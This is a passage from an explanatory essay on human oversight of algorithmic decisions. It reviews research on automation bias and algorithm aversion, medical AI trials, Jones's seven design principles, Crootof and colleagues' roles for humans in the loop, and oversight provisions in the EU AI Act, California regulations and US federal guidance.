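The other seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input, usually from someone who can overrule the algorithm, understands it, and considers all the relevant information. Green found no definition precise enough to tell whether a given reviewer qualifies. He cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's recommendations made people trust the incorrect ones more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. Some European and British guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. But if an algorithm is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who reverses more than 10% of its decisions will increase the number of errors, even if she catches all of the algorithm's mistakes.

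He concludes that people cannot reliably do the oversight that these policies require. He bases this on other research and did not measure results under the 41 policies. He notes an important exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of their algorithm's errors. They also hear what the caller says, so they have something to check the score against. This probably helped, and someone who sees only the algorithm's inputs does not have that advantage.

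Green's second finding is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and needs to be good enough for the purpose if it does. In another of his examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

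These examples show officials relying on a human overseer to defend a questionable system, but not how often agencies would have rejected such systems if no policy had called for oversight. That frequency would be much harder to establish, and it matters for Jones's argument because her definition applies only if the law leaves people worse off.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments on professional overseers, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained AI systems on the results to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 human-resources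 and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The researchers randomly gave 477 of the professionals a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. Another 474 got a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics, and 460 had no AI. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

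The warning made little difference. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The generic AI pushed their choices against Italians, but its effect on women is less clear. The professionals had favoured women when they had no AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, says that the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women, but one section of the full report says only that it reduced the bias against men.

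But the professionals did not defer much to either AI. Even when it strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. It cost the professionals money:

| Average performance of applicants | No AI | With generic AI | If the professional had always followed the generic AI |
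|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (points repaid on a loan of 100) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring (sums completed) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The gap may be overstated, because the researchers did not test their AI on a separate set of applicants. The professionals were also doing an odd task, and without an AI their choices were no better than random, so they had little expertise to bring to the review. Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues note that other researchers have repeatedly found the same thing: access to an AI's advice does not improve people's decisions, and they would do better to follow it.

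The experiment gives mixed support to Jones's causal claim. Human oversight failed to prevent discrimination, as she would expect, but mostly not because the overseers had stopped thinking for themselves. They ignored much of the good advice and still absorbed some of the bias. A law that only warned reviewers against trusting the machine too much could lead them to ignore even more good advice.

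### Doctors working with AI

The evidence of deference is better in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

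There is also some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this, but the study had no comparison group, and patients or workloads may have changed over the same period.

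A much larger trial in Sweden shows that people can still work well with a machine. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. A single radiologist then read each mammogram, except those with the highest scores, which two radiologists read. The radiologists still decided whom to call back.

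Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although this difference could have been due to chance. In the interim results, AI had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

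The mammography trial is strong evidence against the idea that anyone who works with a usually reliable machine will perform badly. It is weaker evidence that a human improves on the machine, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists read the images themselves, with the AI directing their attention, whereas a legal reviewer often receives a finished decision to approve or reverse. The trial cannot show which part of the arrangement made the difference, but it supports Jones's view that how people and machines work together matters more than whether a human is present.

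### From the laboratory to the law

None of these experiments tests a legal mandate. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did not have to explain themselves to a rejected applicant or worry about an appeal. Experimenters also decide how often the machine is wrong, and people may behave differently when errors are rare. In the mammography experiment, researchers included wrong suggestions on purpose, so the results show how misleading a bad suggestion can be, but not how many cancers a hospital would miss.

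A mandate can also change what an organisation does before any reviewer sees a case. After the Uber ruling, a company might give its reviewers more time and authority, or decide that a particular decision isn't worth automating. It might also hire people to approve decisions without considering them, and keep records that suggest they did. A laboratory task doesn't measure any of these responses. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, they found that people generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The employer's wishes could therefore matter more than how well any one reviewer resists automation bias.

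The most direct test would be to compare similar agencies before and after some of them became subject to a mandate, to see whether their final decisions improved. Green wants agencies to gather at least some of the evidence before they use an algorithm. He found no policy that required them to test beforehand how people would work with it, and he proposes "institutional oversight" to fill the gap.

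Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while agencies could rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm for decisions that need little discretion. In the cases between, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them. Agencies would test how people and the algorithm perform together, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them once the algorithm was in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

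This puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system and makes it harder for its leaders to blame a junior employee. It would also be slow, and the tests beforehand would have the same limits as other laboratory work. Much would depend on the monitoring. Green suggests tracking overrides, which could reveal racial disparities, but the agency would also need to find out which overrides were right to know whether its reviewers are reducing errors.

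## The seven principles and current AI law

Green would make an agency justify each algorithm before using it. Jones proposes something looser, a set of principles that lawmakers, designers and users would work out together for each kind of system. She calls this tying a "policy knot," a term Jackson, Gillespie and Payette of Cornell University coined for the way policy, design and practice shape one another. One of their examples was Girls Around Me, a phone app that combined location services with Facebook profiles to show users which women were nearby. The app used information that was already available, but probably not in a way the women expected.

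Jones wants lawmakers to keep policy, design and practice in balance. To identify problems, she borrows a method from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who compares what is legal, what is safe and what people actually do. A law is too lax if it permits unsafe conduct and too strict if it forbids safe conduct. If people behave unsafely, they are uninformed or irrational. If they ignore the law, it is obsolete or the authorities aren't enforcing it.

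Jones thinks the usual styles of regulation are poorly suited to automation. Detailed rules cannot anticipate every setting, so a company may obey them all and still defeat their purpose. Setting a goal and letting the company choose the method works only if someone can define good performance in advance and check for it. A regulator can count car crashes, but nobody can observe whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Companies know their own systems best, but Jones considers it too lenient to let them define and manage the risks with no outside standard. Her principles are meant to supply that standard while leaving designers some freedom.

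### How much to automate

Jones relies on the four-stage model in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) for deciding how much to automate. In a lender's system, the stages might be collecting an applicant's records, estimating the risk of default, deciding whether to refuse the loan, and sending the applicant a letter.

The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and then checks how it affects the operator's performance, including workload, awareness and skill. In Jones's example, people and machine do better with automation at level five, where the computer acts only if a person approves, but do worse above level seven, where it acts first and then informs the person. The designer would then choose a level from five to seven by considering how reliable the automation is and how severe the consequences of its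 errors would be. Risk here means the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information if the automation is reliable, but for choosing what to do only when the risk is low.

The stages are harder to separate in an office. A loan officer may officially make the decision but have little to go on except the computer's score. The lender could then call the decision stage manual even though the analysis stage had effectively settled the outcome. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in the SCHUFA case. Specialists also have doubts about such models. In a reply to another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

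Jones objects that the designer considers harm to society only at the end, with little guidance on how to assess it. She wants lawyers, ethicists and the public to help at that point.

### The seven principles

Jones modeled her principles mainly on the Fair Information Practice Principles, drafted in the 1970s, which cover notice, consent, access to one's data, security and redress. Lawmakers have built them into nearly every privacy law, and Jones hopes they will use hers the same way. She also draws on Charles Billings's 1991 principles for aircraft automation. Billings wanted the pilot to stay in command and designers to automate a function only for a good reason. He also said that automation should never fail silently and that designers must expect pilots to rely on it once it proves reliable. Jones objects that his list leaves out wider social concerns, such as whether a design takes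 account of both men and women.

She illustrates each of her own seven principles with automated decisions based on big data and with self-driving cars:

1. Risk. Nobody should deploy an automated system without assessing the risks to the people who work with it and the people it affects. User testing might show that staff find a credit-scoring program easy to use, but not that scoring people on their health records could shut sick people out of credit.

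2. Transparency. Operators should be able to understand what the system is doing and why. A self-driving car must tell its driver enough to know when and how to take over. Jones means something narrower here than the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who want access to the data and source code of scoring systems so that someone can hold their owners to account.

3. Errors and limitations. Failures "should not be surprising, silent, or irresolvable". A car's designers should set its alarms so that drivers trust them and don't switch them off, and drivers should know what the car does badly. Her example in 2015 was driving on roads covered in leaves.

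4. Diversity and discrimination. Designers should examine their own assumptions and test for discriminatory effects. In Boston, the Street Bump app detected potholes through sensors in drivers' phones. Smartphone ownership was uneven, so the city risked overlooking potholes in places where fewer people had one.

5. Sensitive situations. Private information, private places and vulnerable people call for extra care. The retailer Target used shopping habits to identify pregnant customers and mailed coupons for baby products to a teenager who lived with her parents, which revealed her pregnancy to them.

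6. Man-machine comparison. Designers who shift part of a task between people and a machine should find out who is still involved and how the change affects them and values such as privacy. They should also consider the harm of leaving the job to people. As an example, Jones praises an article by Bankston and Stepanovich that imagines computers flagging private emails and then people doing the same work. They conclude that the invasion of privacy happens when the government collects the messages, whoever or whatever reads them.

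7. Predictability. Designers should keep an inventory of the system's predictable and unpredictable behaviour. Jones imagines Target's system finding that newly pregnant women buy alcohol. The finding would be surprising but foreseeable, because Target built the system to learn what they buy. If the company then sent them coupons for alcohol, it would be because nobody had thought about what the system could do.

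These principles are broader than a rule that only requires a human. They apply whether a designer adds a person or removes one, and they cover people who never touch the controls. They can also apply to many kinds of machines. Jones deliberately made them hard to answer alone because she wants designers, users, investors, lawyers and others to discuss them together.

Jones calls the seven principles "likely incomplete and certainly underdeveloped", and it is difficult to say when someone has broken one. She sets no threshold for how much risk or discrimination should stop a project. She says the law should help decide which risks to assess and enforce the assessment, but she doesn't give the job to any particular body. She also doesn't rank the principles, although they can conflict. A lender that wants to test for racial discrimination may need data on its applicants' race, which the principle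 on sensitive situations gives it a reason not to collect.

Jones says that testing in real use would have helped with traffic safety. Houston could have tried cameras at a few intersections and counted rear-end crashes as well as T-bone collisions. This would probably have revealed the trade-off earlier. The city would still have had to decide how many extra rear-end crashes to accept for each T-bone collision prevented, and the principles don't help with that decision.

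### What the human is supposed to do

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), cites Jones repeatedly and says lawmakers should answer a more basic question before they write a rule, namely why the human is there at all. Some rules add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, on the assumption that the combination will have the strengths of both. The professors call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname of the Fitts list. The combination can also have the weaknesses of both and introduce new sources of error.

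They illustrate this with the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted an error-prone navigation system and ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The helmsmen then transferred steering control without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in small type that neither of them noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Distrust of the machine contributed to this accident, so teaching overseers to be more suspicious would not have been enough to prevent it.

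Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human in the loop may have. The person may correct the system's mistakes, take over when it breaks down, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those it judges, or be accountable for the result. The person may also stand in for other people and human values, slow the process down, keep a job that automation would remove (the "warm body" role), or help users deal with the system. One person can have several of these roles at once.

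The roles require different powers. A reviewer who is meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is meant to justify a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it. A reviewer whose employer only wants someone to blame, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge", needs neither. If a mandate doesn't state the role, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding.

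Michigan's unemployment agency shows that a reviewer can reduce errors and still leave far too many. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the lower error rate is consistent with reviewers catching some of the system's mistakes.

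### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. The required oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is, much as a designer varies the level of automation under the four-stage model.

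Other articles cover much of the same ground as Jones's principles:

| Jones's principle | Closest duties in the AI Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Providers manage risks throughout the system's life. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers also assess effects on fundamental rights. | Most private employers need not assess effects on fundamental rights. |
| Transparency | Providers supply instructions for interpreting the output. People can ask for an explanation of some decisions about them. | Nobody has to show that overseers understand the instructions in practice. |
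| Errors and limitations | Systems keep automatic logs. Providers declare how accurate they are and make them robust against faults. | There is no general minimum accuracy. |
| Diversity and discrimination | Providers check their data for bias. | There is no general duty to test for bias in the decisions people make with the system. |
| Sensitive situations | Stricter duties apply to listed uses, and some uses are illegal. | Sensitive situations outside the lists get less protection. |
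| Man-machine comparison | Human oversight must suit the risk and setting. | Nobody has to compare the arrangement with a person or the machine deciding alone. |
| Predictability | Providers plan for foreseeable misuse and monitor systems after sale. | The Act does not ask for a separate inventory of unpredictable behaviour. |

The overlap doesn't show that Jones influenced the Act. "Automation bias", for example, was a standard term in human-factors research long before her article. The Act applies to fewer machines than her principles do. It leaves self-driving cars, one of her two test cases, mostly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

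Unlike Jones's principles, the EU AI Act is enforceable. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties for high-risk systems. The Act also resolves one of the conflicts between her principles by letting providers, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for making nobody responsible for the combined system of people and machine. Providers had to design for oversight, but deployers only had to follow the instructions. Deployers did not have to train overseers, give them authority, or keep them from becoming tired or overloaded. Crootof and colleagues also worried that the draft gave overseers so many abilities and tasks that they would be overloaded and easy to blame.

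The final Act partly fixes this. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though legislators can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act still has no specific rules on workload or fatigue.

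Article 14 also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if reviewers miss most mistakes, but the article doesn't require testing reviewers and the system together. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such testing, since a warning made little difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Article 14's practical effects won't be clear for some time, because the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. That part took effect in July 2026, separately from the proposal on GDPR Article 22. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

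### Human review in American rules

California defines human involvement more exactly. Under regulations the state's privacy agency finalised in 2025, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, a business that makes significant decisions about people, such as those on loans or jobs, without such a reviewer must notify them and generally let them opt out. In many cases, the business can offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision instead of an opt-out.

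This partly answers Green's complaint that policies leave "meaningful" review undefined. But a business can avoid these duties altogether by appointing a reviewer who qualifies, so it has a reason to claim that its staff analyse cases even if they mostly approve them. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar incentive in American medical law, where companies whose software supports a doctor's decision can avoid costly regulation by keeping the doctor in the loop.

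Federal policy is closer to Jones's approach. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which told agencies using "high-impact" AI not only to provide suitable human oversight but also to test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They had to give people harmed by a decision access to human review and, where feasible, an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, though, which weakens them.

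Even a trained reviewer with real authority may defer to the machine. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI assistance when it gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot failures after using a system repeatedly. Neither the Californian definition nor Article 14 explicitly requires such a test.

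### When detailed rules work

Crootof and colleagues point to three areas where American regulators already treat people and machines as one system. The most detailed rules are for trains. Designers of equipment that stops a train automatically must allow for the limits of an operator's memory and attention, keep her actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, and give her enough warning before she has to act. Displays may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information must appear in the centre of the operator's view.

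Nuclear regulation combines a general duty with long technical guidance. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island exposed a reactor's core, partly because one instrument showed that an open valve was closed and none showed whether water covered the core. The regulator now expects certain applicants to design control rooms to current human-factors principles, and its guidelines on interfaces run to 563 pages. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration gives much more general advice, such as making an interface "logical and intuitive to use". But makers of some devices, including chest-compression machines, must test whether the intended users can use them effectively.

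The railway rules are a problem for Jones's preference for general principles. They are the kind of specific command she distrusts, yet they deal directly with how operators lose awareness and come to rely on a machine. So a rule can be detailed without being automation-centred. Even the 1893 coupler law, a command about equipment, seems to have reduced the accidents it targeted. Crootof and colleagues also warn that generalities on their own "are at best little more than platitudes".

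Jones could reply that she expects lawmakers to build specific laws and regulations on her principles. The three examples also give her some support. Train cabs are fairly similar, and everyone agrees that trains should not crash. Medical devices vary more in their users and surroundings, and the advice on them is correspondingly looser. Decisions about benefits or jobs vary at least as much, and people disagree about what makes them fair. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where lives are not at stake. They call their three examples successful but give no accident figures to show how much the rules helped.

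One of the railway requirements would be easier to use elsewhere. Companies have to record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service. A benefits agency could record how many of the computer's errors it expects its reviewers to catch, then check a sample of their decisions.
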